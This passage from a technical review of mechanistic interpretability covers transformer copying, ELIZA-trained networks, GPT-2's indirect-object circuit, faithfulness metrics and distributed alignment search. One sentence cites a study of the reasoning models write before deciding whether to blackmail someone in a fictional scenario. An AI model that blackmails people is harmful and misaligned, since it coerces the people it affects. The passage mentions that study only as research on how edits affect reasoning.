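Other studies of copying support the main result. The prediction that repetition would cause trouble came from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* In its experiments, networks trained on strings without repeated tokens handled longer strings much more easily than those trained on strings with repeats. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers of about 160 million parameters on strings containing the same sequence of tokens twice. They failed to copy correctly once the duplicated sequence was too long for them to tell the two occurrences apart by the preceding tokens.

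*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect much like that of $\alpha$. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers, some without position encodings, to copy strings of two symbols. After training on strings where both symbols were equally likely, the networks copied similar strings perfectly but did poorly on others. Training on strings with varying proportions of the two symbols made them almost perfect on every kind of string tested, though they still failed on strings longer than those in training. Wen and colleagues also inspected the attention of one small network with position encodings. Some of its attention went to the markers around the input, which could serve as fixed points for calculating a position. Other patterns looked like those of an induction head. Wen and colleagues concluded that the network combined the two methods.

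The absence of position encodings might itself limit copying, but a theorem by Guo and colleagues about this limit can't explain errors on ELIZA passages of 20 letters. They proved that when a transformer without position encodings receives a long enough run of one repeated token, numerical rounding hides the effect of another copy on its next prediction. The network then can't both copy the whole run and stop at the right place. For a network with $D$ layers and $p$-bit numbers, the proof guarantees this only for runs longer than $D \cdot 2^p$ tokens, which is more than 500,000 tokens with eight layers and 16-bit numbers.

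Trained networks fail on much shorter strings than the proof requires. Guo and colleagues trained five standard designs, one without position encodings, on strings of up to 2,000 letters. When a string repeated a single letter nearly 2,000 times, every design averaged below 26% accuracy.

They also trained a network with a different representation of position, which allowed an unusually precise test of its mechanism. Four attention heads received each token's distance from a marker as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Two positions 5,005 apart have the same four remainders, since 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. A network that copied by these remainders should therefore begin to confuse positions just beyond that length. Training used at most 2,000 letters, and accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 5,000. On random and moderately repetitive strings, it then dropped sharply just past 5,005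 in all three training runs. Content matching would not explain a failure at that particular length. The ELIZA experiments did not test such an exact prediction, so their drops in accuracy are compatible with a wider range of mechanisms.

Copying by position is not always the more robust method, either. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studied a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the network must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In each training sequence, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger, $\ell$, equalled the number between the token to be repeated and the second trigger. The answer was therefore always in the middle of the sequence, and a network could find it without looking at the trigger.

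Whether training produced this shortcut depended on how much $\ell$ varied. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with a given $\ell$, Kawata and colleagues measure the lack of variety by

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ is 1 if $\ell$ never varies, and about 0.14 if it takes each value from 10 to 19 equally often. They proved that a one-layer transformer, under a simplified form of training, learns an induction head if $R$ is low enough and the shortcut if $R$ is high. The shortcut fails when the two stretches of filler differ in length. The more possible trigger tokens there are, the lower $R$ has to be for the transformer to learn an induction head.

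That shortcut uses a memorised position, whereas ELIZA's construction calculates the position each time from the lengths of the passages. This explains why using position is fragile in the shortcut but more reliable than using content when text repeats in the ELIZA case. In both cases, training favoured the cue that was reliable in the data. Whether a network relies on content or position therefore depends partly on its training data, so a finding about one ELIZA dataset may not hold for transformers in general.

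### Editing ELIZA's earlier replies

To distinguish between the two history mechanisms, Friedman and colleagues ran an experiment instead of relying on attention scores. They edited one of ELIZA's earlier replies so that counting the user's messages would give a different answer from reading ELIZA's replies, then checked what the network wrote at the next relevant turn.

The experimenters tested how the networks cycle through a template's reassembly rules by editing an earlier reply. Suppose the rules are A, B, C and D, in that order. ELIZA uses rule A the first time the template applies, but the experimenters replace that reply with one that uses rule C. The next time the template applies, a network that counts the template's past uses should use rule B, while one that reads its last reply from the template should use rule D. The networks almost always chose the rule that comes after the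 one in the edited reply.

To test the memory queue, the experimenters removed evidence of a recall. Suppose ELIZA has stored two of the user's remarks, first one about a boyfriend and then one about a mother. When ELIZA recalls the boyfriend, the experimenters replace that reply with a fixed null reply. At the next recall, a network that tracks the queue from the user's messages should move on to the mother. A network that counts its own recalls would miss the one that was replaced, so it should bring up the boyfriend again. Here too, the networks almost always did what the second method predicts. The published dataset contains about 23,000 examples for the cycling test and 10,000 for the queue test.

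This is good evidence that the networks depend on their earlier replies. The edit changed only an earlier reply, and the next answer changed as one of the two methods predicted. If the edit had merely disrupted the networks, their answers should often have matched neither prediction.

The experiment provides less evidence about how the networks use those replies. It changes the text, not the activations, so it can't show which heads or layers find the earlier reply or what information they pass on. In the training conversations, ELIZA's replies were also always consistent with the user's messages. A network might compute both a count and a record of the last reply, then follow the reply whenever they conflict. It would answer the edited conversations the same way as a network that never counts.

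One result suggests that the networks don't follow the hand-written algorithm exactly. In the edited cycling conversations, they generally began with the prefix of the predicted rule but copied the rest of the reply less accurately. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this may be because different rules copy different parts of the user's sentence. If one internal record of the chosen rule controlled the whole reply, the prefix and the copied passages should have changed together. The errors may mean that separate computations produce the prefix and the copied passages, but they could also occur because ELIZA could never have produced the edited conversations.

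Unnatural edits have given misleading results in other work. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined the reasoning that language models write out before deciding, for example, whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten changes to that reasoning usually had little effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Replacement sentences that the model generated in the same context had much larger effects. A handwritten edit can therefore make text seem less influential than it is. This is not a serious worry for the ELIZA result, because the edits there had a large and specific effect, but it would have been a reason to distrust a finding of no effect.

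Friedman and colleagues say their analysis of the trained networks is incomplete and suggest causal methods, which intervene on a network's internal computation, as a next step. In their data, a small change to ELIZA's rules altered how useful its earlier replies were.

### A change to the null template

When a sentence matches no template, ELIZA either recalls an earlier remark or gives the next of the null template's five replies. In the original training data, it moved one place down the list of null replies in both cases. To study the errors on unmatched sentences, Friedman and colleagues generated a second dataset in which ELIZA moved down the list only after giving a null reply.

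| User's message | Original rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Matches no template | Null reply 1 | Null reply 1 |
| Contains a remark to store | Stores the remark | Stores the remark |
| Matches no template | Recalls the remark | Recalls the remark |
| Matches no template | Null reply 3 | Null reply 2 |

A network that uses earlier replies to determine the next null reply needs only the last null reply under the changed rule, but under the original rule it must also account for any recalls since then. This would explain why the networks made no errors on unmatched sentences until the user had stored a remark.

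Networks trained on the second dataset did better overall. Their accuracy on unmatched sentences still fell as the number of stored remarks rose, but less steeply. The original cycling rule therefore probably caused part of the difficulty with empty queues.

The improvement also helps to distinguish the two methods. A network that works only from the user's messages can follow the original rule by counting unmatched sentences. To follow the changed rule, it would also have to work out which of those sentences had triggered a recall and leave them out of the count. If the networks had tracked the null replies this way, the change should have made the task harder.

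## What kinds of evidence support a claim about a mechanism?

Friedman and colleagues relied on errors, attention scores and edited replies, and did not change their networks' activations. Researchers have applied a wider range of methods to a smaller problem called indirect object identification (IOI), the task of finishing a sentence with the right name. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice.

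In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the next name in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They proposed a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the remaining name.

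### Errors and new inputs

A behavioural test needs only the model's answers. The researcher works out what an algorithm would answer for a range of inputs and checks whether the model gives the same answers. A model that always chose the second name would get the sentence above right, but it would fail on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. Wang and colleagues' sentences used both orders, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, so it was not choosing the second name every time.

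Correct answers on a set of test sentences do not show which rule a network uses, because different rules can give the same answers. Suppose a network completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It could be choosing the name that appears once or the name that wasn't mentioned last, and both rules give the same answer for every sentence of this form. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a different kind of sentence or evidence from inside the network.

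The 99.3% figure also depends on the scoring, which compared only the two names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, accepted any word as the model's answer and took the one it gave the highest probability, which was right on 92% of their sentences. On another set of prompts, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. An account of how GPT-2 gets the answer right may therefore leave a fair number of wrong answers unexplained.

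### Attention patterns

A head's attention weights show which positions it reads from. At the end of the sentence, three heads in GPT-2 small give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. A head can't take information directly from a position that gets no weight, so attention patterns rule out some routes through the network.

Attention weights don't show what a head does with the words it reads. In GPT-2 small, three heads that attend to "Mary" make it a more likely answer, while two others that attend to it make it less likely. To separate the two groups, Wang and colleagues passed names through the weights that each head uses to write its output. For the first three heads, which they called name movers, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the other two, the negative name movers, this happened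 98% of the time when the researchers reversed the sign of the output.

The position a head attends to may also hold information about other tokens, such as the record of the previous token that an induction head relies on. Barez and colleagues describe a 2019 debate over whether attention was enough to explain what happens inside a model. Examples like this one suggest that attention isn't enough.

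### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To probe an ELIZA network for the number of remarks in its memory queue, a researcher would record the activations at one layer during thousands of conversations and label each recording with the true number. The researcher would train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the activations contain information about the queue.

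A probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that a powerful probe can memorise the labels or compute the answer from other information in the activations. Researchers check for this with a control task. For example, they might give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the network is unlikely to represent, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 93% on the random ones, its success on the real task would be very weak evidence that the network represents the real labels.

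Even a selective probe leaves open whether the network uses the information. To find that out, the researcher has to change the activations.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the model's output changes. Later layers still take input from the component, so the researcher has to replace its activation with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input.

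Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, including that a name comes next, but removes the information about which name.

If performance falls when a component is replaced, the network depended on that component, at least with that replacement. However, removing almost any component does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) controlled for this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters by comparing the effect of removing a task's circuit with that of removing a random set of components of the same size and types. Removing the circuit did more harm for most of their six tasks, which included indirect object identification (IOI) and addition.

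Li and Subramani then removed the circuits of the other tasks for comparison. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and feedforward layers, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing those of other tasks. A second method of finding circuits gave a difference of 5.4 points. Most of the shared components they examined in one model were feedforward layers, which may do general work that every task needs. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. We can therefore know that a component is necessary for a task and still learn little about how the model does that task in particular.

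### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. Suppose the other input is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to", where the answer is "John". If copying one head's output from this sentence into the original run makes the model favour "John", that output helps determine which name the model chooses. Unlike a probe, patching therefore provides evidence that the network uses the information.

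*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching can go in two directions. Putting a component's activation from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary. Putting its normal activation into a run on the altered input tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer.

A head's output can affect the answer through many later components. Path patching separates these routes by replacing the output only along chosen paths. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by replacing each head's output only on its direct path to the final scores, while the other heads received the original output. They then looked for earlier heads that affected the name movers' queries, and for heads that affected those heads in turn.

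The resulting circuit starts at the second "John". From there, duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both kinds of head pass on the position of the first "John". Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for "subject") move this information to the end of the sentence and change the name movers' queries so that these heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

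Path patching showed that the S-inhibition heads affected the name movers, but not what information they sent. Wang and colleagues then varied the repeated name and its position separately, and found that both mattered but position mattered more.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. It doesn't explain the feedforward layers. The model could still do the task after losing any one of these layers except the first, but not after losing all the layers after the first.

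### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one (right minus wrong) after mean ablation of everything outside $C$.

A circuit is *faithful* if it performs about as well as the model, meaning $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The full model's lead was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% as large.

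A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the task. It should then respond to damage as the model does, so for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus$ means "without".

A circuit is *minimal* if it contains nothing irrelevant. Every component $v$ should make a difference in at least some circumstances, so there should be a set $K$ of other components for which

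$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

Faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gets the answer right if either one works. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes all of $C_1$, the proposed circuit is empty and fails, while the full model still gets the answer right using $C_2$, so $C_1$ is incomplete. The two circuits together are complete. They are also minimal, even though removing one component of $C_1$ has no effect until $C_2$ is removed.

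GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had previously contributed little or done something different, now copied the name to the output. The researchers added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

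Necessity and sufficiency can therefore differ. The name movers contribute much of the intact model's performance, but they are not necessary, because the backups can replace them. An experimenter who had only removed them might have concluded that they hardly mattered. Components can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four language models, removing just 20 connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 on a task that depends on whether something is alive. The circuits that could do the task alone were often much larger.

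The IOI circuit did well on some completeness tests, responding much as the full model did when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found differences between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's lead. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the lead by only about 1%. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, closer than the 26-head circuit did, and only the completeness tests showed that this smaller circuit was incomplete.

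*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" in a newer sense, to mean how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed from the model. A perfect circuit scores 0. Many published circuits would score poorly under either definition. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many do not pass strict tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

### How the test affects the score

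The figure of 87% comes from one of many reasonable ways to test the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit using several other methods. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher ones. Some combinations of methods scored the circuit above 100%, which means it gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Others scored it below 0%, which means it ranked the wrong name ahead.

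A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on when the results are averaged. Suppose the right name leads by 4 and 0.1 in the full model on two sentences, and by 3 and 0.5 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads before dividing, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures by taking the percentages first. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit's faithfulness varied widely between sentences, so it matched the model poorly on many of them even when the average was good.

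Some of these disagreements arise because different replacements test different things. Miller and colleagues describe a small transformer, compiled from a RASP program, that computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection appears necessary, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, which makes the connection appear irrelevant. For IOI, zero ablation also tests how the model determines that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation tests only how it chooses between names.

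The choice of replacement doesn't always matter in an ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. When the experimenters removed certain heads, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, whichever of three replacements they used. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also gives some reason to trust a circuit that works after mean ablation. It argues that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help it, so a circuit is unlikely to work by accident.

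Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods under fixed conditions. It defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ measures the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to a specified altered input, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. The benchmark then calculates two scores over circuits $C_k$ that contain different proportions $k$ of the model's connections:

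$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best. Leaving out GPT-2's negative name movers could improve CPR but would make the circuit a worse description of the model.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, one method of finding circuits had a CMD of 0.29 when it used mean ablation and 0.03 when it used activations from the altered input. Random circuits scored 0.75. But the benchmark tested both versions with activations from the altered input, which gave the second version an advantage because it had used the same kind of activations to choose its connections.

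*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). For GPT-2 on indirect object identification (IOI), the best CMD was 0.02 and the best CPR was 2.43. CPR is average faithfulness, and CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1. The same circuits could not have achieved both scores, because a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. Calling a circuit "faithful" therefore means little unless the writer says which score is meant. Several methods reached a CMD of 0.01 on IOI in Llama-3.1 8B. Their circuits matched the model's preferences almost perfectly, but entrants did not have to explain what any component did.

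A circuit can also look better than it is because of which connections a test keeps and how many prompts it uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared tests that keep only the circuit's connections with tests that keep every outgoing connection from its components. The looser tests raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 100 prompts to test false claims that were close to being true, such as that a set of heads of a given size could carry the answer. Simple estimates supported these claims 38% of the time, partly because the set that scores best among many candidates on a small sample often does so by chance.

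### Other sentences and other models

Later work on GPT-2 small has largely confirmed the main classes of heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used learned features instead of whole heads and found features that matched the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads.

It also found that the circuit differed slightly depending on which name came first, and two other studies support this. Miller and colleagues measured higher faithfulness for "When John and Mary … John" than for "When Mary and John … John". Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that GPT-2's circuits fell into groups that depended heavily on name order. In Pythia, smaller changes in wording mattered instead. The 2022 circuit may therefore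 average over several related mechanisms.

Different models can also do the same task with different components. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. One run needed a single attention head to carry the answer to a task and another needed five, although their accuracy was similar, at 99% and 97%.

Different circuits can implement the same algorithm, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, yet those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference when the researchers trained small transformers to use two different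 rules.

The circuit that researchers find can depend more on their method than on the task. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for the same task, and the results had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. The circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two 7-billion-parameter models before and after further training taught them to fill in hidden words in any order. Both versions of each model did well on IOI, but the overlap between their 1,000 most important connections was only 0.19 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Kong and colleagues do not treat these sets as complete circuits, and the low overlap alone can't show that the models had changed their algorithm.

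### Predicting new behaviour

A correct explanation should predict what the model will do on inputs that were not used to find it. Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

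This is evidence against the rule "choose the name that wasn't mentioned last", which would still give "Mary" every time. But a simpler rule, in which every mention of a name makes it a less likely answer, would predict the same errors. The three-step algorithm doesn't fully fit either, because it would discard both names and output nothing, yet the model still ranked the right name higher 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences, and that someone could have found the sentences without knowing the circuit. Guo and colleagues' prediction that copying would fail just past 5,005 letters was a harder test, because few other explanations would have predicted that number.

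### What a writer can claim

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and new inputs | The model behaves as the algorithm would on these inputs, or the algorithm is wrong | Whether another algorithm would give the same answers |
| Attention pattern | The head reads from this position | What information it takes, and what effect that has |
| Probe with a control task | The activations contain this information in an easily readable form | Whether the network uses it |
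| Ablation that harms performance | The network needs this component, given this replacement | What the component does, and whether other tasks need it equally |
| Ablation that has no effect | The network can manage without this component | Whether the intact network uses it |
| Activation patching | This activation helps to determine the output on these inputs | Which route the effect takes, and what the activation represents |
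| Path patching | The effect travels along this route | What information travels along it |
| Faithful circuit | These components reproduce the behaviour to a stated degree, in a stated test | Whether the circuit is complete or unique, and which algorithm it runs |
| Successful prediction | The explanation holds beyond the inputs used to find it | Whether a rival explanation would predict the same result |

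## How is a network tested against a program, variable by variable?

Activation patching can show that an activation affects a network's output without showing what the activation represents. To test whether it represents a particular variable in a candidate program, researchers can replace it with the activation from another input. If it does represent that variable, the network's output should change in the same way as the program's output does when the variable is given its value from that other input. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea as a relation in which a network and an algorithm respond in matching ways to matching interventions.

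### Swapping the value of a variable

The researcher first writes the program as a causal graph. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the graph has input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes for the intermediate variables, and no loops. Every node $\eta$ except the inputs gets its value from its parents:

$$v_\eta = f_\eta(v_{\mathrm{parents}(\eta)}).$$

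To intervene on a node, the researcher fixes its value, whatever its parents are, and recomputes everything that depends on it.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects $w, x, y, z$, and the answer is true if the objects are equal within both pairs, $(w, x)$ and $(y, z)$, or within neither. An obvious program computes two intermediate variables, "$w = x$" and "$y = z$", and checks whether they have the same value. For the input A, B, C, D, both variables are false, so the answer is true.

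An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is A, B, C, D and the source is E, E, F, G. In the source, "$w = x$" is true. When the researcher puts that value into the program's run on the base, the first variable becomes true and the second stays false, so the answer changes to false. The researcher then copies the network's activations at a proposed site from the source run into the base run. If the site represents "$w = x$", the network's answer should also change to false.

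Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the program predicts. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\mathcal{N}_{H\leftarrow H(s_i)}(b_i) = \mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow V(s_i)}(b_i)\,\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $H$ the site, $\mathcal{A}$ the program and $V$ the variable. The subscripts mean the site or variable has the value it takes on the source, and the bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree. As Méloux and colleagues explain, an IIA of 1 for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect on the network and the program. In practice, researchers can test only a sample of pairs.

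### Separate neurons, or separate directions

In the simplest case, each variable has its own neurons. A program is a *constructive abstraction* of a network if the network's neurons divide into non-overlapping sets, one for each variable and one for leftovers, and a function $\tau$ can translate each set's activations into the variable's value. For every input $x$ and every intervention $I$ that has a counterpart in the program, the translation must satisfy

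$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_I(x)) = \mathcal{A}_{\tau(I)}(\tau(x)).$$

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the program.

This definition can be too strict, as Geiger and colleagues show with a network of two hidden neurons. The network reports whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. The program stores the first input as $V_1$ and the second as $V_2$, then checks that both are true. The network computes

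$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right.

Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1) and the experimenter swaps $V_1$. The program now has two true values and answers "true". But if the experimenter swaps $h_1$, the network still answers "false":

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Answer |
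|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with $h_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base after a swap in rotated coordinates | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. Rotating the activations back gives two coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. If the experimenter swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the network outputs "true", as the program predicts. The network therefore contains the program's variables, each spread across both neurons.

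In a *distributed abstraction*, an alignment map converts each layer's activations into new coordinates, and each of the program's variables corresponds to its own set of coordinates instead of its own set of neurons. The map has to be invertible so that the experimenter can edit the coordinates and turn them back into activations. A rotation is one such map, but the definition also allows far more complicated ones, which can produce false positives.

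### Learning the directions

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds the directions by training. The researcher chooses a site, such as one layer at one token position, and a number of dimensions $k$. DAS then learns a matrix $R$ with $k$ orthonormal columns, which are directions of length one at right angles to each other. If $h_b$ is the base activation and $h_s$ the source activation, the swap produces

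$$h = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

The term $R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$ measures how far the source differs from the base along each of the $k$ directions. Multiplying by $R$ turns those $k$ numbers back into a change in the activations. The part of the activations at right angles to the chosen directions stays as it was in the base. In the two-neuron example, $k$ is 1 and $R$ is the column (0.94, 0.34). The source differs from the base by exactly this vector, so the swap gives (0.60, 1.28), the last row of the table.

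During training, the program supplies the correct output for each swap, and DAS adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs match. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. The original method requires trial and error to find the right $k$, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns $k$.

On hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues found directions in a small trained network that gave an IIA of 100%. They also got 100% on a second task, in which a language model compared two sentences that differed in one word. The variable was whether one word implied the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that the directions for this variable encoded the two words separately. The swap had moved both words, and the network could still compute the relation between them afterwards. In the equality network, they could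 not break the variables down into the original objects. Even a perfect IIA may therefore not show whether a network has already computed a variable at the site or has only gathered the information it needs to compute it.

### Testing ELIZA's reply counter

A researcher could use the same method on a network trained on ELIZA conversations. Friedman and colleagues did not do this, so the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose the template 0 I REMEMBER 0 has three reassembly rules, and a variable called the reply counter holds the number of the rule to use next.

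| Counter | Rule | Reply to "I remember the garden" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do you often think of 4? | Do you often think of the garden? |
| 2 | Why do you remember 4 just now? | Why do you remember the garden just now? |
| 3 | What else do you remember? | What else do you remember? |

In the base conversation, the user says "I remember the garden", which matches the template for the first time, so the counter is 1. In the source conversation, the user says "I remember the sea", which matches the template for the second time, so the counter is 2. After the swap, the program predicts "Why do you remember the garden just now?", which uses the rule from the source and the words from the base. If the network's reply were about the sea instead, the site would contain more than the counter.

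Suppose the researcher tests 1,000 pairs and the network gives the predicted reply in 940 of them, for an IIA of 94%. This figure is a little too generous. If the three counter values are equally common, the base and source have the same counter in about 333 pairs, so the swap should change nothing. A site unrelated to the counter could pass on all of those. If the network was right on 330 of the 333 and on 610 of the other 667, the more informative score is 610/667, or 91%. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports separate scores for pairs that change the variable and pairs that don't.

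There is also a problem that more pairs of the same kind would not solve. The two ways of cycling through replies, counting the user's earlier matches ($m$) and reading the number of the last rule used ($r$, or 0 if there wasn't one), are two different programs for the counter:

$$\text{counter} = (m \bmod 3) + 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{counter} = (r \bmod 3) + 1.$$

In an unedited conversation, the two formulas always give the same value, so the two programs predict the same reply after every swap and get the same IIA. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, explain that the score can't separate such programs because it depends only on their outputs after an intervention, not on their internal workings.

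Editing an earlier reply in the base conversation would not help, because the swap overwrites the base's counter. The edit has to be in the source:

| Source conversation | Counter from matches | Counter from the last reply |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier match, answered with rule 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two earlier matches, answered with rules 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| One earlier match, with the reply edited to use rule 2 | 2 | 3 |
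| One earlier match, with the reply edited to use rule 3 | 2 | 1 |

With a source like the third one, the first program predicts "Why do you remember the garden just now?" and the second predicts "What else do you remember?" Friedman and colleagues' edits to the text already suggest that their networks would follow the second program. A successful swap would also show where in the network the counter is.

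### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar choice between two programs in a real language model. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so the model might go six steps round the circle from August to February. It might instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February. Both procedures give the same answer, but only the second produces the number 14 along the way.

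The model's errors were a first clue that it might not represent months as a circle. It was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 68% of the time when it fell in the next year and 31% in the year after that. A circle has no first or last month, so going past December should not have been especially difficult.

Feucht and colleagues then used DAS to look for three variables at the last token of the question: the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. For example, if the base asks for two months after April and the source for six months after October, replacing the base's starting month with the source's should produce December. They did the same for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums. For each task they drew 4,096 pairs from questions the model answered correctly and kept 512 for testing. The table gives the best IIA at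 layer 18.

| Task | Starting value | Amount to add | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
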